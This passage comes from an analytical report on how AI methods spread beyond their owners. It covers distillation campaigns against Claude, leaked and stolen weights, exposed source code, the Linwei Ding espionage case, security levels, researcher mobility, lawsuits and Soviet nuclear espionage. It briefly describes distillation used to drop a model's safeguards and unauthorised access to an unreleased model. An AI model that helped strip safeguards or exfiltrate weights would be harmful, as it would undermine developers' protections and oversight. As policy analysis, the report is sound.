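| Half of the progress | 2.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| None of them | 1.3-fold | 8.8 years |

Shared methods together save this developer about seven years. If safety researchers supplied a tenth of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and nobody else would have found their methods, losing their work would delay the developer by less than two months.

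## Copying, leaks and theft

A developer can also obtain work that its owner never meant to share. Companies train models on a rival model's answers, people with access to a system leak its weights or code, and employees copy internal documents. Some of this material is ready to use, while the rest is useful only to somebody who already has chips and skilled engineers.

### Training on a rival's answers

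Distillation starts with a set of prompts. A developer sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the fragments *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training reduces

−Σ log *π*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

where *π* is the probability that the student gives to each fragment after seeing the prompt and the earlier fragments. A fragment to which the student gives a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 90% adds only 0.11. Pretraining uses the same calculation on mostly ordinary text.

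Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company doing this can see the probability that the teacher model gave each possible word. If the teacher was 60% likely to write "car" and 30% likely to write "vehicle", the student model can learn both figures from one example. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose, and needs many answers to learn as much.

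In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
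|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by AI agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges, but their number is a poor guide to their value. OpenAI's supervised training for InstructGPT used only about 13,000 prompts, so even DeepSeek's share would be large for that kind of training.

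Several of the alleged uses involve alignment methods. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had already used V3 this way, and a better judge makes the same published method more effective. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for acceptable versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using a rival's aligned model to instil quite different principles in its own.

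Distillation also spreads the results of unpublished alignment research. Claude's answers reflect its training on human and AI feedback, and a student model that imitates them picks up some of the same helpfulness. So while a model is on sale, keeping its training method secret does not fully stop others from gaining the method's benefits. The student's developer also chooses the prompts, so it can leave out requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original safeguards.

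All of this is Anthropic's account. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and account data, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The statement does not include the underlying records, so readers cannot check the attribution. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

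DeepSeek has denied deliberately training V3 on text by OpenAI's models, but that denial does not cover the charge about Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, places the accusation in a long dispute over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. Anthropic alleges a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is different from a court finding of theft.

### How much time distillation saves

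Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no estimate in months. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving in compute can be roughly converted into months.

The conversion needs a rate of progress. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, put the halving time for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at about eight months. The training compute of frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year. If distillation cuts the compute requirement by a factor *k*, and the developer's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor *g* each year, the time saved is

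*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

*g* is about 2.8 for a developer with a fixed stock of chips and about 14 for one whose training compute also grows fivefold a year.

| Reduction in compute from distillation | Time saved with fixed chips | Time saved with fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 months | 3 months |
| 3-fold | 13 months | 5 months |
| 5-fold | 19 months | 7 months |

These time savings are large compared with the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. But the estimates rest on a guess, and the benefit probably varies a lot between skills. Companies that could not distil would also put more effort into other methods, so their lag would grow by less than the figures in the table.

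Distillation cannot remove the lag entirely, because an outsider can copy a model only once it is available. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Even then, MiniMax had to collect answers, train on them and test the result.

A hidden programme also risks detection, because the teacher's owner can see every request. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. To avoid this, a programme can run an open-weight model on its own chips and distil that instead. This teacher would be weaker, but it may have acquired some of the closed models' abilities, because all three accused companies publish their models' weights.

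### Leaked weights

Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. The largest model had 65 billion parameters. It was a base model, so its new users still had to train it to follow instructions.

In March, researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, using 52,000 instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600 in total. They did not need the leaked weights, but anyone who had downloaded them could repeat the procedure. That person would avoid the expensive pretraining and gain, through distillation, much of what OpenAI had achieved with instruction training.

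In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to be from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. These leaks mattered less because Meta and Mistral also publish weights deliberately. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, four and a half months after the first leak. If the leak did not influence that decision, it gave the public access to a strong Meta model at most four and a half months early.

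Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that somebody who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model immediately, without doing any research. The thief can also train it further. Making the next model is much harder, although the weights may reveal some of the methods used to make the current one.

Running the model takes hardware. The memory needed just to hold it, in bytes, is

*parameters* × *bits per parameter* / 8

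At 16 bits each, LLaMA's 65 billion parameters take up 130 gigabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces this to about 33 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits, or the memory of 18 H100 chips. A small group could run the leaked LLaMA model, but it would need a small data centre to do much with a stolen model of Kimi's size.

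For a programme with enough chips, the benefit of stealing a released closed model fades quickly, because within a few months it could download an open-weight model of similar ability for free. Stealing an unreleased model gives a longer advantage, because the thief gets it before the company releases it, and a similar open-weight model usually appears only some months after that release.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes how an unauthorised group reached an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The group got in on the day Anthropic opened the model to a limited set of users. People who reach a model this way can use it, but they don't have the weights, so the company can end their access.

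### Models made for safety research

Safety research can give a thief more to steal. The same essay lists several kinds of model that companies keep for internal use. Helpful-only models have no built-in safeguards, and researchers often use them to test how much harm a system could do. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to show a fault, such as pretending to be aligned, in order to study it. Companies also train some models on hazardous material, such as biological data, to find out what an attacker could achieve.

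A helpful-only model would save a thief some work, but perhaps not much, since people with a model's weights can often undo its safety training. A model with extra training in biology or hacking is a greater concern, because the company has added skills that the released version lacks. A model organism would be of little obvious use to a criminal who wants reliable help. The essay warns that some internal versions may never go through the tests that would show they need stronger protection. It calls for companies to keep an inventory of these versions and assess what each could do if stolen.

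### Leaked code and stolen methods

In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic made information about Mythos Preview public earlier than planned. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant.

Claude Code is a program that gives a model instructions and tools, runs commands and returns the results. Its source code contains no model weights, so anyone who has the code still needs a model to run with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques of this kind are cheap to apply and could let small teams get more from public models. The code would therefore help somebody with an open-weight model more than somebody with no model. But working examples of similar programs were already available, which reduces the gain.

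Internal discussions can leak too. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare weights with "algorithmic insights", their term for techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A stolen insight can improve every later model the thief trains, rather than providing a single model as stolen weights do. But to use an insight, the thief needs compute, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

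DeepSeek shows how large those other costs can be. The company reported spending $5.6 million on compute for V3's final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited in the RAND report estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Someone who stole the complete training recipe for V3 might avoid many failed experiments but would still need the hardware.

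The report's own example of a valuable insight is a safety method, RLHF. In the example, an adversary who obtained its core techniques before researchers described them in public could greatly improve any language model it trained. Timing matters more than this example suggests. When Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017, nobody had a large language model worth applying it to. OpenAI's later knowledge of how to make it work on GPT-3 would have been a better target for theft, until the company published most of that too in March 2022.

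Stealing a method gives an advantage only until the method becomes public, so theft adds little to what hostile actors learn from openly published safety research. Theft matters much more for methods that companies keep secret for years and for safety work that they decide to withhold.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft in AI involved the infrastructure for training models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

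The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. This knowledge could raise *f*<sub>h</sub> in the formula of Pilz and colleagues, which is the number of calculations a given sum of money buys. It would have helped with a shortage of computing power, which safety papers cannot relieve, but only for someone able to buy or manufacture thousands of chips.

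| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Prosecutors charge Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft |
| February 2025 | A new indictment has seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage |
| January 2026 | A jury convicts him on all 14 |
| August 2026 | The judge overturns the seven espionage convictions |
| September 2026 | The judge sentences him to one day less than a year in prison |
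| October 2026 | The US imposes sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him |

The judge upheld Ding's theft convictions but found too little evidence that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In the ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's sentence also includes nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing.

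There is no public evidence that anyone built anything with the files. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could recreate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the documents. The expert was arguing one side's case, but events in China suggest the same. Several leading investors turned down Ding and his first business partner, and one wanted more detail on how the project would work. Ding later won a place in a start-up programme that normally invested $300,000 in each company.

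A message from Ding's recruiter suggests another obstacle. One Chinese company worried that Google's engineers might adapt badly elsewhere, because Google builds most of its infrastructure itself and integrates it closely. Documents about such a system are also much less useful without the rest of it. Ding's first partner, for example, planned to buy Nvidia chips, so detailed descriptions of Google's own chips would have been of limited use.

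### How well developers protect their work

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for model weights in a report for RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably resist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added five matching levels for methods.

| Level | Attackers a system could probably resist | What protecting methods involves |
|---|---|---|
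| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats |
| 4 | Most routine operations by the leading hacking institutions | Isolated facilities and vetting to government standards |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of them | Still stricter separation of people and information |

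*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3 in 2026, an estimate based on the essay's own judgement rather than an audit. If that is right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model. The essay also says that Anthropic has some level 4 measures, but that by the company's own plans its security falls short of where it wants to be within about a year. Work on the highest level is at an early stage, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only the first revision of a detailed standard for it.

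Methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through a casual conversation at a party. The experts rated threats from human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. They were giving their opinions and did not test any company's defences.

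Stronger protection for methods would also change how researchers work. At the top two levels, companies might have to restrict their employees' travel and communication. They would tell each researcher only what their work requires, so fewer people could check one another's results. The RAND report accepts that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. A spy agency would then find it easier to learn how to make that company's model than to steal it, but would need the chips to use what it learned.

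### Cases that nobody has detected

Google learned of Ding's presentation in Beijing from an outside tip. An investigator had questioned him about other files three weeks earlier and closed the inquiry after he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The case might never have become public if Ding had kept quiet about his plans or left for China a few weeks sooner.

If each theft has probability *p* of coming to light, and *n* cases are known, the expected total is about *n*/*p*. Three known cases would suggest six in all if half come to light, and 60 if one in twenty does. Nobody knows *p* for AI companies, so the known cases give a minimum number of thefts but can't show how often theft happens.

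Some types of case are also much easier to detect than others. When somebody posts weights online, everyone can see the leak. A company can search its logs for distillation, but it cannot count the campaigns it has missed. A spy who copies a training method and passes it only to a hidden programme may leave no public sign. Public leaks are therefore overrepresented among known cases, and the thefts that would help a hidden programme most are the least likely to be among them.

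Companies' incentives further distort the record, because breaches embarrass them and accusations against foreign rivals can support their case for export controls. Some accusations may be wrong, so even a minimum count should include only cases with good evidence. In January 2026 the Department of Justice described Ding's conviction as the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, but by the end of August only his convictions for theft remained.

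## Researchers who change employers

A researcher can take useful knowledge to a rival without copying any files. Papers mostly report what worked, but researchers also remember which experiments failed, which settings kept a training run stable, and which promising results from small runs did not hold up in larger ones.

Researchers who know which methods failed at their last employer can save their next one many experiments. Suppose a team has 20 plausible ways to improve a model, only one works, and each needs a large experiment to test. If the team tries them in random order, it needs 10.5 experiments on average to find the one that works. If a new colleague has already seen 15 of them fail, only five remain, and the average falls to three. The colleague can help in this way without knowing which method works or sharing any document.

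Von Hippel observed in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that much engineering know-how is too specialised for anyone to publish. Engineers must either develop it themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask other specialists, and those most likely to know often work for a competitor.

### Evidence from other industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process 12 to 18 months after it was made, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. These averages don't separate hiring from other routes, such as suppliers, customers and conversations between engineers. A rival that knows how a product works may still be unable to make it.

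Ideas appear to spread more slowly when measured by citations. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after someone has used an idea and written up the result, whereas Mansfield measured when rivals had the information.

Neither measure identifies who carried the knowledge. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut came closer in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They examined which later patents cited important semiconductor patents, and used the names on patents to follow engineers from firm to firm. Knowledge stayed local in only some regions, notably Silicon Valley, and the engineers' moves helped explain the pattern. However, firms in the same valley share universities and suppliers, and a firm may hire an engineer because it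 is already working on the same problem.

To get around that difficulty, a study needs the number of job moves to change for some unrelated reason. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used an accidental change in Michigan's law on non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Michigan had refused to enforce such agreements since 1905, but in March 1985 it repealed the ban as part of a wider antitrust reform. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis do not mention non-competes, and two Michigan labour lawyers told the researchers that the change had surprised everyone.

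Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who, before the reform, had patents in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. They compared the change in how often inventors moved in Michigan with the change in the other states, so that anything affecting all the states equally would cancel out.

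| Group in Michigan after 1985 | Change in the rate of moving |
|---|---|
| Inventors outside the car industry | −19.8% |
| Additional change if an inventor's skills were unusually specific to the firm | −11.0% |
| Additional change if an inventor worked in an unusually narrow technical field | −12.4% |

"Unusually" here means one standard deviation above the average. The model multiplies the effects, so an inventor who was that far above average on both measures would have moved at

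0.802 × 0.890 × 0.876 ≈ 0.63

times the expected rate, a fall of about 37%. Michigan's inventors did not move less than before in absolute terms. Their mobility levelled off while it kept rising in the other states. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), the journal version, reports the same general pattern.

The Michigan study measures inventors' moves but not how much knowledge moved with them. Later work on similar laws comes closer to measuring that. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that stricter enforcement led firms to invest more in research but reduced the number of patents. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found that innovation fell, and concluded that a drop in the number of new firms could not explain the whole decline.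 They think the likely cause is that less knowledge flowed between firms.

California does not enforce non-competes, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all have their headquarters there. The people with the most specialised knowledge, whom Michigan's change in the law held back most, can therefore usually go straight to a competitor.

### Movement between AI developers

AI researchers often change employers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the people behind nearly every significant frontier model back through OpenAI, which had drawn its own people mainly from the research group Google Brain. It treats these moves as a way of transferring knowledge, but a shared employment history doesn't show which methods the researchers took with them.

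Larger datasets are better for measuring how many people move between firms than what knowledge they take with them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most received 55.8% of incoming AI workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. On average, 72.6% of the firms at the centre of the American AI network stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. But the paper identifies AI workers by keywords in job titles and descriptions, so most of the people it counts have probably never trained a frontier model.

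Two commercial datasets cover the leading developers more directly. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki Data's analysis of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used its own tracking of professionals for an earlier report, and Fortune (2025) summarised the figures.

| Company | Hires for each departure (Zeki) | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire) |
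|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | – |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | 78% |

Zeki's figure for DeepMind is from the third quarter of 2026 and the others are from 2025. SignalFire's percentages cover people hired in the previous two years. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

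A company that is growing fast has a high ratio of hires to departures even if many people leave. If staff numbers grow by a fraction *g* in a year and the company makes *r* hires for each departure, the share of the original staff who leave is

*g* / (*r* − 1)

Zeki puts average yearly growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. That implies yearly losses of about 7% and 21%. These loss estimates are rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods.

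Even the lower rate makes a widely shared secret hard to keep. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, or 60% in all. Suppose *n* people know a method, each leaves within a year with probability *d*, and each leaver joins one of these rivals with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of them takes the method to a rival is

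1 − (1 − *dq*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* = 0.6 and 20 people, this is about 92% if a fifth of the staff leave each year and 58% if 7% do. If only five people know the method, the figures fall to 47% and 19%. The formula assumes that people leave independently, but colleagues often follow each other. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers joined him soon afterwards. When colleagues leave in groups, leaks are less frequent than the formula predicts, but each one reveals more of the secret.

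Zeki also reported that DeepMind was losing ground in large language models and systems that combine text with images, since 19.2% of leavers specialised in them and only 15.6% of joiners did. This is a fall in share, but if DeepMind was still hiring two people for every one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Rivals still gained people who knew its methods, and a company doesn't lose its methods when people who know them leave.

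Secrecy may encourage researchers to leave. In 2025 DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and began holding back some sensitive ones on generative AI for six months to keep competitors from benefiting. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the lab lost researchers at the same time as it introduced the new rules, which may have made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish. Pay, morale and the prospect of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic are other possible explanations. But if Hurd is right, a company that stops publishing a method loses some of the people who know it, and they can tell a competitor more than the paper would have.

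### Safety researchers and the spread of human feedback

None of these figures separates safety teams from capabilities teams, so they don't show how often people move between the two. Some safety researchers have moved between leading companies. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and later joined the start-up Thinking Machines.

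The early history of RLHF suggests that such careers matter. Habryka credited only one rival, Anthropic, with its own RLHF process before ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written the 2017 paper. Habryka's claim is slightly too strong, because DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT. But DeepMind researchers had also helped write the 2017 paper. Although the paper had been public for five years, the companies that used its method early on chatbots were ones where its authors had worked.

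One explanation is that the authors knew how to make the method work. Another is that they cared about it more than other people did, and so persuaded their employers to pay for it. In the second case, the paper already contained enough information to use the method, and the authors brought the conviction that it was worth using. DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI, which Anthropic had described publicly, suggests that a strong team can work from a publication once it wants to.

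### Meta's recruitment in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire experienced researchers on a much larger scale, to staff a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would not match Meta's highest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues.

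No authoritative count exists of those who accepted. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an automated compilation of press reports, lists 41 direct moves between leading laboratories up to August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. A second compilation by the same service, *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind*, lists 43 moves over a similar period among a slightly different set of companies. In both, moves peaked in June and July 2025. Both include only moves that made the news, mostly those of well-known people, and the true numbers are probably far higher, judging by Zeki's much larger dataset.

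Meta's recruitment is a poor test of what knowledge people take to a new employer, even though many arrived at once from the same few companies. In the same months, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's founder in charge of the new unit and continued to expand its data centres. Any of these could explain a better model afterwards. A disappointing model would not prove that the recruits knew nothing useful, because they may have lacked the data or software that their methods depended on. Meta also lost one person for every three it hired in 2025.

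Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, by contrast, have built competitive models without recruiting from the same pool as the leading American companies (Fortune, 2026). A 2025 Hoover Institution study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. Roughly a quarter had spent time in the United States, often only briefly. A team with good engineers, thousands of chips and access to published papers and rival models' answers can therefore get within a few months of the frontier without former employees of OpenAI or Google. It is not known how much sooner DeepSeek would have got there with such people.

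### Lawsuits over departing staff

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets by hiring its staff, and named eight former employees in its complaint. xAI alleged that two of them had taken source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter (Engadget, *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*). It later narrowed the case to Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who gave a presentation when OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, and wanted to know how xAI had made its model Grok 4 (Stempel, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Developers apply most alignment methods at the post-training stage, so the alleged secrets were close to the subject of safety papers.

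Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes Judge Rita Lin's conclusion that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged theft, or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. She wrote of the later version that employers routinely ask candidates about past work. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing in a separate suit.

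Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. In March she refused xAI a six-month pause to investigate, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. In June she dismissed the case again without allowing another attempt. xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

No trial tested the evidence, and the legal question is narrower than whether knowledge moved. A legal analysis on Mondaq explains that having a secret without using it is not misappropriation under the precedents the court followed, and that judges will not infer use merely because somebody took a similar job at a competitor. A company can therefore lose such a case even if a former employee's experience helped its rival.

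Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer hardware, so it is useful here only as an analogy. Apple accuses OpenAI, its hardware start-up io Products and two former Apple employees of a coordinated scheme to obtain confidential information (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). Apple's alleged evidence is more concrete than xAI's. Apple says one former employee kept a company laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of hardware files (The Irish Times, *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft*, 2026).

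OpenAI denies the accusations and alleges that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple says it has found nothing to support this. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The trial is due in July 2027.

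Hundreds of people had left Apple for OpenAI, and Apple's lawyer told the court that only a few were "bad apples". People who change employers mostly bring ordinary professional experience, which their former employer has no right to stop them using.

### How to tell whether a method moved

A company that catches up after hiring a researcher may have been about to do so anyway. Suppose two similar companies are both eight months behind the leader, and only one hires the researcher. A year later, that company is four months behind and the other is five months behind. Since the other company gained three months without the hire, the hire accounts for at most about one of the four months gained.

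The comparison works only if the two companies were alike. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using stock-market data, and found that firms whose position in the network of AI hiring improved sharply were afterwards worth more than firms with similar earlier trajectories. That supports the idea that hiring matters, but investors also respond to a famous name, and researchers like to join companies they expect to do well. The rise in value also doesn't show which methods, if any, the researchers brought with them.

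Epoch AI estimates that a follower needs perhaps three months to train a model with a new method, so a new hire probably contributed little to a model released a few weeks after they joined. The most convincing evidence that a method passed between companies would be an arbitrary setting or a mistake that both share. Two companies may independently choose the same sensible design, but they are unlikely to share these by chance. An investigator could look for such matches with access to both companies' code, which outsiders lack for closed models.

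### Recruitment into a hidden programme

Knowledge moves easily between public companies, where researchers can choose freely among well-paid jobs, often in the same city, and announce the move online. Recruitment into a hidden programme differs in nearly all these respects. The programme cannot advertise, and it has to vet each candidate without revealing much to those who refuse. Someone who accepts may have to give up publishing, move abroad or lie to former colleagues.

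Suppose that 20 people know a method and a fifth of them leave each year. If six in ten leavers join a leading rival, the formula for leaks between rivals gives a 92% chance that the rival gets at least one of them in a given year. If instead one leaver in a thousand joins a particular hidden programme, the programme's chance is 0.4%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a programme that targets the right 20 people with enough money or pressure could have a much higher chance. States do recruit this way. China's effort to build advanced chipmaking machines has reportedly drawn on former engineers from the Dutch company ASML.

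A programme might also not need to recruit from outside. A government could assign engineers from its own country's AI companies, and a company could staff a hidden project with its existing employees. These people would already have the know-how, and their professional profiles would not need to change. Zeki and SignalFire would record nothing, because their data come from information that people or companies make public.

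Researchers who join an isolated programme know the methods their former employer used when they left, and that knowledge goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, developers at the frontier will need only an eighth as much after two years. A public company keeps up by hiring again and by letting its researchers talk to people elsewhere. A hidden programme that discourages both would depend more on what others publish, including safety papers, and its experienced staff would help it judge which of those papers to try.

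## What past secret programmes took from open science

A hidden AI programme that relied on other people's publications would have many predecessors. Governments, and at least one religious cult, have worked in secret on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ciphers and chipmaking machines. Historians know a good deal about where these programmes got their knowledge, but they can study only the ones that came to light.

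### Flerov and the missing papers

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in Germany at the end of 1938, and for more than a year scientists everywhere could read about it in ordinary journals. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. Two years later, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he read some recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb in secret, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

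American physicists had been holding back papers so that Germany could not use them. Flerov could infer from the gap in the journals which subject mattered and that capable people took it seriously, but not how to build a bomb.

Flerov's letter probably mattered less than popular accounts suggest. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American efforts since shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and in *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit those reports with drawing the Kremlin's attention to its own nuclear scientists. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. An archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, attributes the programme to pressure from Soviet scientists and intelligence from abroad. Flerov had also written to Kurchatov, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

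### The Smyth Report and Klaus Fuchs

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of its wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. The report concentrated on physics and left out most of the engineering, but it disclosed that the project had produced two bomb materials, uranium 235 and plutonium.

The Soviet Union also had secret information from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. According to a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the Soviet designers already had plans of their own, but their leader, Yuli Khariton, thought it safer to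 copy a bomb that had worked.

Copying the American bomb took the Soviet Union four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton first asked for 70 people, had to explain why he needed so many, and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Manufacturing caused the most trouble, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. Hundreds of research institutes, design bureaus and factories across the country took part, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

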